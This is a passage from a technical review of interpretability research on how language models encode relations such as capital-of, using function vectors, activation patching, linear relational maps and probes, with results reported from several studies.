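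Adding the vector to the final position about a third of the way through the layers raised GPT-J's accuracy on bare inputs from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover only inputs that each model already answered correctly when given ten examples. The vector for capitals also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the vector it wrote "you think of Amsterdam".

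The method does not work everywhere. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors and task vectors extract similar information, but reported no success getting function vectors to work on bare inputs in Gemma 3 models.

### A reference to a function, or a preference for capitals

Todd and colleagues compare the function vector to a reference, a value that a program uses to point to one of its functions. The vector causes later layers to map "Netherlands" to "Amsterdam" rather than doing the mapping itself.

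The additive description is a simpler explanation: the vector just raises the scores of all capitals, and the country's own contribution picks out the right one. Some evidence supports this. Under the logit lens, the top words for GPT-J's capitals vector are "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". Hendel and colleagues found "Paris", "Madrid", "London" and the word "capital" itself among the top ten for their vector. Both vectors are much like the vector *c* that Lv and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which favoured capitals whatever the country.

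To test whether favouring certain words is enough to explain the vectors' effect, Todd and colleagues constructed new vectors that favour the same 100 top words as the originals. The substitute scored 4.8% on antonyms, compared with 48.2% for the original, and 58.1% on capitals, compared with 83.2%. Favouring certain words is therefore almost useless for finding opposites but helps considerably with finding capitals, perhaps because there are few capitals and each is strongly associated with one country. However, the capital score varied widely between runs, and a substitute that matched the scores of all 50,000 words did worse, at 29.0%.

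A better test is to vary the layer at which the function vector is added. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the vector makes the same direct contribution to the final state at any layer. But its effect falls off sharply when it is added in late layers, so the direct contribution is not enough, and the layers after the point of insertion must process the vector. This rules out the simplest additive account, but later layers could still convert "capital of" into a general preference for capitals, regardless of the country.

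It is also unclear how abstract the vector is. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. Such a vector would be more like a blended example than a rule, although later layers might respond to both in the same way.

### Relations stated in words

A question about a fact normally names its relation instead of demonstrating it. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) studied prompts that contain an explicit request. Variengien and Winsor assembled 15 tasks from six domains, ranging from questions about short stories to code completion, and tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In a typical experiment, the donor prompt contains a story and a question about its city, while the receiving prompt contains a story about Bob in Paris and a different question. Copying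 the final position's middle-layer state from the donor prompt to the receiving prompt makes the model answer "Paris", applying the donor's question to the receiving prompt's story.

Request patching takes the internal state that represents the request in one prompt and inserts it while the model processes another. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the patched model gave the correct answer at least 70% of the probability it had without patching. A request taken from a single trusted prompt could also be reused to protect a model against distracting instructions, which raised Pythia-12b's accuracy on such prompts from 15.5% to 97.5%. Most of the tasks have their answers in the text, but the collection also includes factual recall, such as which continent Muhammad Ali lived on.

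Variengien and Winsor write their requests like database queries, such as one that selects the name from the context where the role is "city". This is the record description, in which the story is the record and the request chooses the field. Wang and Xu later described a very similar swap as applying a function to an argument. Either description would have predicted the results, so the results were not the reason for choosing one over the other.

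The year before their paper on functional abstraction, Wang and Xu studied the relation alone with Britney Whyte in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). They added noise to either the subject or the relation in prompts such as "Given banana, the color of this fruit is", then restored states at the final position one at a time. In Mistral-7B, restoring a state in layers 0 to 3 had no effect. Restoring one in layers 4 to 15 helped when the noise was in the relation but not when it was in the subject. From layer 16 onwards, it helped in both cases. The states in layers 4 to 15 therefore seemed to carry the relation without the subject.

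They then copied final-position states between questions that differed in both parts. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across ten relations in a 32-layer model, with layers numbered from 1.

| Copied up to layer | Donor's relation applied to receiver's subject | Donor's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 2.1–8.3% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 82.3–91.3% | 2.9–8.5% |
| 18–32 | 2.4–6.3% | 87.3–97.5% |

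The relation states also worked in text that contained no relation. When Wang and colleagues inserted one into a prompt containing little more than "Given France,", accuracy was usually close to that of the full question. It was clearly lower only for harder relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation. This is close to the Peru experiment at the start of this section and, unlike Hendel and colleagues' version, needs no examples. It suggests that a relation state can supply the whole question, not just make the model favor one question over another.

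In another experiment, they asked chat models questions such as "What is the currency of Germany?" and inserted the state for "capital of". The models followed the inserted relation in 71.5% to 91.8% of cases, depending on the relation. Adding a sentence such as "Actually, I am asking the capital city" to the prompt instead worked in only 1.8% to 15.8% of cases. One would expect chat models to follow such a plain correction much more often, so these low figures may be due to how the researchers phrased or scored the baseline.

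### Paris, French, Japanese

Agarwal measured how the effect of copying the final-position state changes with depth. Besides capitals and languages, his prompts asked for past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols. He calls the subject the "entity".

In the relation test, the two prompts share an entity. If the donor prompt is about the language of France and the receiver prompt is about its capital, the transfer succeeds when the model answers "French". In the entity test, the prompts share a relation. If the donor prompt is about the capital of Japan and the receiver prompt is about the capital of France, the transfer succeeds when the model answers "Tokyo". The onset of each effect is defined as the first tested layer at which the success rate exceeds 40% and remains above 40% at the next tested layer.

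| Model | Layers in model | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 |

The relation therefore takes control 10 to 16 layers before the entity does, or 31–44% of the network. This order held in every model at thresholds of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, but the size of the gap is less certain. At 50% it shrank to between 4 and 10 layers, because relation transfer rises gradually while entity transfer rises steeply.

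The relation test can't distinguish copying the relation from copying the answer, because "French" is the donor's own answer. Agarwal addressed this by changing both the relation and the country. The receiving prompt is "The capital of France is" and the donor is "The official language of Japan is". In Llama-3-8B, the outcome depends on depth as follows.

Copying the state in the first few layers makes little difference, and the model still answers "Paris". At that point, the final position in the donor run contains little information from the earlier words. The receiving run's remaining layers still take in "capital" and "France" from their own prompt as usual.

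When the state is copied around layer 14, the model usually answers "French", which neither prompt would produce by itself. The copied state carries the relation "language" but not yet Japan or its language, so the remaining layers still have to retrieve information about an entity, and the only one available is France.

By about layer 24, the most common answer is "Japanese". The donor's final position already contains the relevant information from "Japan" by then, and the receiving run has too few layers left to replace it with information from "France". The answer switches from "French" to "Japanese" at about layer 18.

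At each model's best layer, the model gave the answer for the donor's relation applied to the receiver's entity in 79–86% of cases. It gave the donor's own answer in at most 11% of cases, and in two of the four models it never did. These are peak values, since Agarwal chose the layer with the highest rate. Random vectors almost never produced either answer, and donors from unrelated prompts produced the first of these answers in at most 3% of cases. Agarwal's swaps at the entity's own token already worked in early layers, so the delay in the entity's effect does not mean that the model is slow to recognize France.

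This result is stronger evidence for separate relation states than a swap at the relation's own words would be, because copying an early state at "capital" is nearly the same as typing a different word there. In Agarwal's middle-layer swaps, the words "The capital of" remain in the prompt with their states unchanged, and the final position could draw on them again in any later layer. Either it rarely does so, or the information it takes from them has too little effect to change the answer back.

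France comes after "capital" in the prompt, so the model processed the country as part of a question about capitals. The answer "French" shows that the country's state could still supply the language. However, like Wang and Xu's swaps, this result fits the record and additive descriptions as well as the functional one.

The order of events gives a mild reason to call the relation, rather than the subject, the function. In the middle layers, the final position holds a relation without a subject, much as a program might hold a function before it has an argument. For most factual questions, the experiments found no stage at which the final position holds a subject without a relation. But the order does not favour a function over a choice of field, because a database query also exists before anyone runs it on a record.

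### Where the two studies disagree

The two copying experiments are equivalent for predicting the next word, so their results corroborate each other. Wang and colleagues replaced the final position's states in every layer up to a chosen one, while Agarwal replaced a single state. There is no later token to read the final position's lower-layer states, so only the highest replaced state can affect the prediction.

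The studies conflict over word forms. When Wang and colleagues tested relations such as past tense and comparative, restoring final-position states helped with a damaged subject from the first layer on, but helped with a damaged relation only in later layers. They suggest that applying a grammatical rule requires less processing of the word's meaning. Agarwal found the opposite order, with the relation first, in prompts that were mostly such tasks. Averaging cannot have hidden an exception for word forms, because copying the final position's state in early layers transferred the entity's answer in only two of his 83 pairs (about 2.4%).

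The results may conflict because the two experiments use different measures. In the noise experiment, a restored state counts if it makes the right answer somewhat more probable, while in Agarwal's experiment a copied state counts only if it changes the answer. Weak information about a verb could reach the final position early and make the right answer more probable without being strong enough to change the answer.

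The prompts also differ in word order. When Wang and colleagues put the relation before the subject, the three stages were less distinct, though the relation's effect still came first. All of Agarwal's prompts use that order, and his gaps are large.

### One relation at two positions

Wang and Xu located the relation at the words that express it, in layers 0 to 10, while the experiments in this section locate it at the final position in middle layers. These findings are compatible because attention copies the relation from those words to the final position, as Geva and colleagues' knockout experiments had indicated. The two papers Wang and Xu worked on together used closely related models, so their layer ranges can be compared. The first two rows below come from the swapping paper, which used Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, and the last two from the earlier noise experiment on the chat version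 of Llama2-7B.

| Position | What its states contribute | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Relation's tokens | Relation | 0–10 |
| Subject's tokens | Subject | 0–14 |
| Final position | Relation only | 9–15 |
| Final position | Relation and subject | 16–31 |

The relation's words lose their influence at about the depth where the relation appears at the final position. The subject follows the same pattern about five layers later. In Mistral-7B, the relation reaches the final position earlier, at layer 4, so it is present both there and at the relation's words for several layers.

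A complete functional description would therefore need two relation states. To turn a capital question into a currency question in this model, an experimenter has to change the state at "capital" in the lower third of the network or the state at the final position in the layers just above. Replacing the state at "capital" in layer 20 would probably do nothing.

### Dependence on format

A function for opposites should be the same whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, plurals, and cause and effect. They presented each in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. In two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice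 prompts for the same relation. In the largest Llama model, vectors clustered more by format than by relation.

The researchers then looked for heads that respond to the relation regardless of format. They compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts and checked whether the outputs were more alike when the prompts shared a relation. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads lie in similar layers to the function-vector heads but are mostly different. The two methods' top 20 heads had between zero and four in common, depending on the model.

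In one example comparing the two kinds of vector, the prompt mixed examples of antonyms and English-to-French translation, then gave the word "salty". Without intervention, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model favoured the French translation. The researchers added an antonym vector from each of the three formats and recorded which word gained the most probability.

| Antonym vector taken from | Function vector promotes | Concept vector promotes |
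|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | the start of a French word for "sweet" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Answers in the multiple-choice prompts begin with this bracket. The function vector from those prompts evidently carries the instruction to answer with a lettered option, and that instruction overrode the relation.

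The concept vectors are closer to an abstract relation, but across the experiments they had smaller effects than function vectors in the matching format, and almost none on a bare input with no examples. They can strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests but cannot introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the function vector should be written as depending on both the function and the format, and that the components that represent a relation most abstractly are not the ones that mainly drive the answer. They leave open whether the two sets of heads work together or the concept heads are a backup.

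Todd and colleagues had called function vectors robust to changes of format, after testing GPT-J with 20 other prompt templates and with ordinary prose. The templates changed the labels and separators around the examples, and accuracy on bare inputs was 40% with them, compared with 57.5% with the original template. Replacing "Q:" with "Input:" is a much smaller change than switching to multiple choice, so both findings can be right.

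None of the seven relations concerned facts about the world, as capital-of does, so the results are only indirect evidence about factual recall. Wang and colleagues' relation states transferred from "Given Germany, the capital of this country is" to a conversational question, but both formats are open-ended English and call for the same kind of answer. Their states, and Agarwal's, might specify "name the capital next" rather than capital-of in general. Copying such a state into a multiple-choice question about capitals would test this.

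### Dependence on language

A multilingual model could use the same relation, such as capital-of, for every language, or a separate version for each. The French row of the table above suggests that function vectors mix the relation with a language. But vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French answers almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did, so the language part looks more like a general signal for "not English" than a signal for a specific language.

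*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined ten relations in Llama-3.2-3B, with parallel prompts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. When the model answered a Japanese question correctly, the logit lens at the final position typically showed the English answer first, at around layer 21, and the Japanese answer only in the last few layers. The relation could also appear in English. For a question about Thailand's official religion, the English word "religion" (or an equivalent) may become the top word at the final position before any answer does. At layer 16, this happened for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of the others.

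This pattern suggests that the languages share one relation and that the model translates the result at the end. The model answered only 21.3% of the non-English questions correctly. In about a fifth of the failures, it reached the right English answer but did not translate it. In the rest, it never reached the English answer, which Lu and colleagues attribute partly to weaker transfer of the relation to the final position.

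The researchers tried to strengthen that transfer with a "recall vector", the average final-position state over five-example prompts from all relations and languages. Adding it in layer 3 at double strength brought the relation's word to the final position more often and raised accuracy. With a second vector that promoted translation, the model correctly translated 67.7% of its correct English answers, up from 39.6%. Together, the two vectors improved accuracy by 19 percentage points on average.

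The recall vector is the same for capitals, currencies and religions, so the model still has to get the relation from the prompt. Lu and colleagues were surprised that such a general signal helped. Their result suggests caution in measuring a relation vector by how much it improves accuracy, because part of the gain could come from a general push towards recalling facts. This concern applies less to inputs such as "France →" or "Given France,", where only the inserted vector specifies the relation.

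The evidence for a shared relation remains indirect. Later layers may not use the word that the logit lens shows, and the study did not copy a relation state from an English question into a Japanese one. Doing so at the final position, in the layers where Agarwal's swaps work best, would be a direct test. The study also covered only one model.

### Combining relations

Programmers build new functions out of old ones. Todd and colleagues tried something similar by adding and subtracting function vectors. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item, another is to copy the last, and a third is to name the capital of the first. From these they computed a vector for a fourth task, naming the capital of the last:

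last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

In GPT-J, this vector gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was given ten examples of the combined task and 15% with a function vector extracted from such examples. The equivalent sum for translating the last item into French was right only 6% of the time, compared with 45% when the model was given examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that the sums work where selecting an item and transforming it rely on separate mechanisms. On that reading, the capital result supports the view that the relation is separable from its argument, because the sum changes which item is selected but keeps the relation.

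Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, combined relations on a larger scale. They first trained each function vector on a small set of word pairs, sometimes as few as ten, without changing the model. In GPT-J, this raised average accuracy on Todd and colleagues' six main tasks from 42.3% to 75.2%. They then combined 118 such vectors to represent relations outside the set. For an analogy such as "nose is to scent as antenna is to what?", they measured how well each vector led the model from "nose" to "scent", turned the results into weights, and inserted the weighted sum of the vectors into the prompt about the antenna.

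On 40 analogies between distant domains, the sum raised the share of problems where the right word was among the model's top five by 20.5 percentage points in GPT-2 and 16.5 in Llama 3.1, which started at 57.5%. On 374 analogies from the SAT, an American university entrance test, the gains in four models ranged from 4.4 to 18.6 percentage points. The sum did not substantially improve results on easy analogies within one domain.

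These results show that later layers respond sensibly to mixtures of relations, which is hard to reconcile with a separate, indivisible code for each relation. They are weaker evidence about what the model does unaided, because training adjusts a vector until the later layers give the desired answers, and the model may never produce such a vector from a prompt. Converting results into weights also involved training, on 2,430 other analogies. Still, training tended to work less well from random values than from the model's own function vectors, so those vectors must already have captured part of what the later layers need.

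## Approximating relations with linear maps and probes

If a relation acts as a function on the subject's state, a researcher should be able to estimate that function from a few subjects and test it on others. Swapping states cannot provide such an estimate, because the model's own later layers still compute the answer. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) replaced those layers with a very simple function for each relation, which multiplies the subject's state by a matrix and adds a constant vector.

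### From derivatives to a matrix

Take the prompt "The official language of Chile is". Let *s* be the state at the subject's last token after some middle layer, and *o* the state at the final position after the last layer. With the rest of the prompt fixed, the layers in between turn *s* into *o*, so we can write *o* = *F*(*s*). *F* is far from linear, but near any chosen point *s*₀, a smooth function is roughly a straight line:

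*F*(*s*) ≈ *F*(*s*₀) + *J*(*s* − *s*₀)

*J* is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives how strongly one number in the output responds to a small change in one number in the input. Collecting the terms that do not depend on *s* gives

*F*(*s*) ≈ *Ws* + *b*, where *W* = *J* and *b* = *F*(*s*₀) − *Js*₀

Every smooth function has such an approximation close to *s*₀, but Hernandez and colleagues make the stronger claim that the same *W* and *b* work for subjects as different as Chile and Japan. To find them, they calculated *W* and *b* at eight example subjects and averaged each. They call the result a linear relational embedding.

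As a made-up example, suppose a state consists of two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the later layers compute *F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*, *xy*). The first output is the score for "French" and the second is the score for "Spanish". The subject France has the state (1, 2), and the subject Peru has the state (3, 2).

| | France | Peru | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F*(*s*) | (3, 2) | (5, 6) | |
| First row of *J* | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
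| Second row of *J* | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (2, 2) |
| *b* = *F*(*s*) − *Js* | (0, −2) | (0, −6) | (0, −4) |

The averages in the last column define the map. For Chile, at (2, 3), it gives 2 + 3 = 5 for "French" and 2 × 2 + 2 × 3 − 4 = 6 for "Spanish", exactly as *F* does. For Senegal, at (5, 0), *F* gives (5, 0), which makes the answer "French", but the map gives (5, 6), which makes it "Spanish". Senegal is further from the examples, and the map's linear approximation of the product *xy* is inaccurate there.

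In real models, the averaged matrix understated how much *o* changes from one subject to another, by a factor of 2.5 to 4.3 in four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked. They attribute this to the rescaling of states inside the model and compensate by multiplying *Ws* by a number *β*, which they tuned rather than derived and set to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J. With *β* at 0, the map ignores the subject, and its answers matched the model's 17% of the time on average. The match rose to 43% with *β* at 1 and 59% with *β* at 2.25.

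### Where the maps work

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same top word. In the example above, the map matches the model on Chile but not on Senegal, so its faithfulness is 50%. The measure compares the map's answers with the model's rather than with the correct answers, although Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts that the model recalled correctly.

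They collected 47 relations that cover facts, common sense, word forms and social stereotypes. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of them. The table gives a selection of the relations.

| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 36% |
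| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% |

GPT-J could name the chief executives of dozens of companies, yet no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% on that relation. Overall, the map did better than the four alternatives, which were applying the logit lens to *s*, adding a fixed vector to *s*, fitting a linear regression to eight examples, and applying the map to the subject's initial token vector. The poor results from initial token vectors indicate that the map depends on subject enrichment in the early layers. The poor results from adding a fixed vector show that the simple arithmetic Merullo and colleagues found at the final position does not describe the whole path from the subject to the answer.

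Most of the relations that linear maps approximate least faithfully have people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations have too many possible answers for a model to encode linearly in one layer. But the number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because comparatives have 57 answers and are almost perfectly linear, while the evolved forms of Pokémon have 44 and reach only 15% faithfulness.

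A relation that fails this test could still be a function, as *xy* is in the example. But a joint lookup with a separate entry for each company would also fail, so failure alone does not distinguish the two. A faithful map is more informative, because if each subject had a separate entry, eight subjects would not reveal the entries for the rest. The capitals map is therefore good evidence against a pure joint lookup of capitals.

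A faithful linear map is consistent with either a function or a record, because reading one field of a vector is itself a matrix multiplication. If the second number in a state directly encoded a country's language, a matrix that multiplied the first number by 0 and the second by 1 would retrieve it. A faithful map could perform this kind of selection, or it could transform information about France into "Paris".

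The maps also provide evidence about separability. Hernandez and colleagues estimated them from prompts that began with other examples of the relation, so the subject's state could already contain information about the question. But the maps worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the subject's name. The wording of the question also made little difference. Faithfulness for capitals was between 84% and 87% in four phrasings.

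The choice of layer mattered more. A map from athletes to their sports worked on states from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J, but its faithfulness dropped steeply at later layers. The drop disappeared when the prompt listed only names and sports, with no words between them. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that in later layers, the states at an athlete's name stop encoding the athlete and start encoding the next word, which in a full sentence is "plays" rather than "basketball".

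### One map for several relations

If each relation had its own function, its map should work poorly on other relations. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying every relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. In the original collection of 47 relations, most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 70% on a different one.

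Christ and colleagues then assembled 79 deliberately overlapping relations. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a character trait were nearly interchangeable, scoring around 65% on one another's subjects. The occupation map did better on character traits than the character-trait map did. Relations whose answers are countries formed another group, although their subjects included cities, foods and landmarks. Similar groups appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B. They conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as the country of something, instead of representing distinct relations.

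Some groups do not reflect shared meaning. The map for a word's first letter worked on superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective. Another group contained relations whose answer is already in the subject's name, such as the mathematician a theorem is named after. Some expected groups did not appear. The gender relations split into one group about roles and another about names, and maps for relations involving age did not work on one another at all.

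These results weaken the idea that each relation has its own function, but one function may still serve several relations. A programmer can write country_of(*x*) so that it accepts a city, a food or a landmark. The map for "food from country" does not seem to contain anything specific to food. That information must come from the subject's state, which for sushi would already favour Japan over other countries. This fits the record description well, with "country" as a field that many kinds of subject share. It also fits the additive description, since one general preference for countries would serve all these relations.

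The overlap helps to explain why Christ and colleagues could compress the maps. GPT-J's states have 4,096 numbers, so each matrix has nearly 17 million entries and 47 matrices have about 788 million. In place of separate matrices, they trained a small tensor network, which takes a vector representing the relation and produces the matrix for it. In its simpler form, the network shrinks the vectors for subject, relation and object to *p*, *q* and *r* numbers, and combines them through one shared block:

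number of parameters = 4,096 × (*p* + *q* + *r*) + *p* × *q* × *r*

With *p* = 50, *q* = 8 and *r* = 50, this comes to about 460,000. Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the separate maps, which averaged 41%.

The comparison favours the network because it learned from the correct answers, whereas each separate map came from eight examples of the model's own behaviour. Christ and colleagues also use "faithfulness" for agreement with the correct answer, so their scores are weaker evidence about the model's computation than those of Hernandez and colleagues. On subjects left out of training, the network averaged 42% on the larger collection, compared with 30% for always guessing the relation's most common answer.

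The network could produce a useful map for a new relation only if its training set contained a nearly equivalent one, except in arithmetic. After training on relations such as "number plus 6" and "number minus 13", it produced maps for unseen additions and subtractions that were right 96% of the time. A network can interpolate between these relations because they differ by a quantity, unlike "capital of" and "currency of".

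### Predicting a map's success without the relation

If recall depends mostly on the subject's state, we might be able to predict which relations have faithful maps without considering the relations themselves. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, propose that a relation is linearly decodable to the extent that its answer is already prominent in the enriched state of the subject. A country's capital would then be easy to decode linearly because it is prominent in the country's state, while a person's father would usually be hard to decode because he is rarely prominent in the person's state.

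To measure prominence, they used the neutral prompt "X is known for". They averaged its Jacobians over several reference subjects of the same type, such as other countries, applied the average to a subject's state, and converted the result into word scores. This readout, which they call the entity lens, involves no question and no list of answers. In its main version, it first subtracts the reference subjects' states, to bring out what is distinctive about the subject:

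lens(*s*) = average of *J*ᵢ(*s* − *s*ᵢ) over the reference subjects *s*ᵢ

For each relation, they noted how highly the lens ranked the answer the model gives when asked. In OLMo-3-7B, the median rank was about 7th for capitals, about 5,000th for fathers and about 32,000th for chief executives. The corresponding linear maps had faithfulness of 88%, 7% and 5%. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation between the lens score and faithfulness was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both order the relations identically. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject was left out, and it rose slightly after controlling for the number of subjects per answer and the frequency of the answer words.

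An independent check gave the interpretation some support. Rohweder and colleagues had the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the correct answer came up. A city's country appeared in 96% of cases and a person's father in 11%. Across 14 relations, this measure had a correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens put the correct answer in its top five.

The correlation is lower in the other six models, from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In two of them, including GPT-J, the ordinary logit lens predicted faithfulness better than either version of the entity lens, so prominence may matter more than this way of measuring it. The correlation also depends on the prompt. In Qwen3 8B, it was 0.24 with "X is" and 0.73 with "Entity: X is known for".

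For two of the 28 relations, which link US presidents to their birth years and election years, the linear maps at first had faithfulness of 100%, but only because the model and the map both predicted a blank space before the year. Leaving this scoring error in would have reduced the main correlation from 0.74 to 0.42.

The hypothesis holds up less well for individual facts. If prominence makes a fact linearly decodable, the map should do best on the subjects for which the lens ranks the answer highly. Within single relations, however, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute much of this to the data. The state for Rolf Thommessen, whom the dataset lists as an actor, yields "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is better known for it. And for 54 of 91 people, the model's answer about where they studied begins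 with "University", which a map can predict without any information about the person. Until someone repeats the test on cleaner data, the evidence concerns relations as a whole rather than individual facts.

### Separating the constant from the matrix

A linear map has a part that depends on the subject, *βWs*, and a part that is the same for every subject, *b*. Apart from the final rescaling, each word's score is therefore the sum of a contribution from each part. If every relation had the same *W* and differed only in *b*, the linear map would match the additive description exactly.

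Rohweder and colleagues came close to testing this by combining one relation's constant with another relation's matrix. They chose 22 countries, such as Australia, whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo-3-7B names both cities correctly. They also asked about the sport and playing position of 24 athletes. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Constant taken from | Subjects | Own matrix | Paired relation's matrix | Matrix from "X is known for" | Constant alone |
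|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the capital constant and the largest-city matrix, the map still produced 12 capitals. Changing a constant that is the same for every country was therefore mostly enough to turn an answer like "Sydney" into one like "Canberra". This fits the additive description, in which the relation favours capitals and the subject favours Australian cities.

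The matrix still matters. When Rohweder and colleagues took it from a question about official currencies, the map named only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The matrices for capitals and largest cities may be interchangeable because both extract a country's cities, which would fit Christ and colleagues' groups. The relations for mothers and fathers would be a better test, since they share hundreds of subjects and the same kind of answer, but the linear maps almost never work for either.

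Even for the countries, the original maps were right only 12 times out of 22. Rohweder and colleagues also chose *β* partly from earlier results for some of the same subjects. An additive approximation does not mean the model itself is additive. Chen and colleagues found that part of the response to a new subject depends on the question, which would not happen in a pure sum.

### Word forms

Morphology, the formation of plurals, past tenses and other word forms, seems to work differently from facts. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) removed the constant from the approximation, leaving only *Ws*. In GPT-J, *Ws* alone matched the model's answer 90% of the time over 14 morphological relations, compared with 95% for the full map. For the other relations they tested, which covered word meanings and general knowledge, removing the constant reduced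 faithfulness from 61% to 40%.

The additive description is weakest for past tenses. No constant favours past tenses over other words, yet the matrix still turns a verb into its past tense, and adding a fixed vector to the verb's state could not reproduce this. This is about as close as the evidence from linear maps comes to the strict functional description. It makes sense that word forms would need a real operation, because almost every verb has a different past tense, so there is no short list of answers to favour.

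The main reason for doubt is the spelling overlap that Christ and colleagues noticed. A matrix that mostly copied the subject would score well wherever a word and its derived form begin with the same token. Xia and Kalita address this with examples in which the map scores the complete derived form higher than the bare stem. They did not edit any states to check whether the model relies on the directions the matrix uses.

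They also tested plurals and the colours of things in other languages, using Llama-7b. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. For colours, the matrix alone scored 19%, the full map 70%, and adding *b* to the subject's state 45%. The colour relation therefore depends mainly on the constant *b*, which could be largely a preference for colour words.

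### Recognizing the relation with a probe

Linear maps are meant to reproduce the answer, whereas a probe can test whether a model's activations reveal which relation is involved. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (April 2026) compares several kinds of activation as inputs to such a probe, in four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model is given a passage with two names blanked out and writes out the full passage. The probe uses activations from the position just before the second name, where the model is about to recall it.

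In the basic test, called five-way and five-shot, a linear probe learns five relations from five passages each and then classifies new passages. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. The probe did best, at 89.7% to 91.1%, when its inputs were the separate contributions of the attention heads to the state at that position. The combined output of the attention sublayer gave 75% to 87%. When the researchers kept only what the heads took from the last token of the first name, accuracy fell to about 65%. Most of the evidence about the relation thus comes from other words in the passage, which agrees with the patching results on how the relation reaches the final position. The probe needs several passages per relation, since its accuracy with one was only 38% to 43%.

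With 16 relations to choose from, accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%, and some relations were much easier than others. In the largest Llama model, the probe recognized nearly all passages about a star's constellation, but only 50% of those about someone's mother, 48% about a child and 41% about a spouse. Precision, the share of the probe's guesses of a given relation that were right, was lower for relations with more possible answers. The online database Wikidata lists 88 answers for constellations and more than 1.2 million for children. Precision was also lower when the same two entities tended to be linked by several relations, as a mother and her child are.

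The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations. Another possibility is that the probe partly detects what kind of answer is coming, since the heads' contributions just before the second name may already include information about that name. An answer that is a constellation would then make the relation easy to identify, while "mother", "child" and "spouse" would be hard to tell apart because all three answers are people. If so, the probe would be detecting something like the coarse properties that Christ and colleagues found.

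### From decoding to use

The probe's success does not show that the model uses the same signals as the probe. The researchers traced the probe's decisions to individual heads and words, but they stress that this explains the probe rather than the model. The same objection applies less strongly to a faithful linear map. Its matrix comes from the model's own derivatives, so it reflects how the output responds to the subject's state, but the later layers could still compute the answer in a different way that happens to give the same result.

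Hernandez and colleagues addressed this by running the map backwards. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". To change the answer to "guitar", they took the final states for Miles Davis (*o*) and for a guitarist, Cat Stevens (*o*′), and calculated how the subject's state would have to change:

change in *s* = *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

They added this change to the state for Miles Davis and let the model's layers continue. Some matrices have no exact inverse, including the one in the worked example, whose second row is twice its first. In real models, an exact inverse also magnifies noise. They therefore used an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions, 68 out of 4,096 for capitals.

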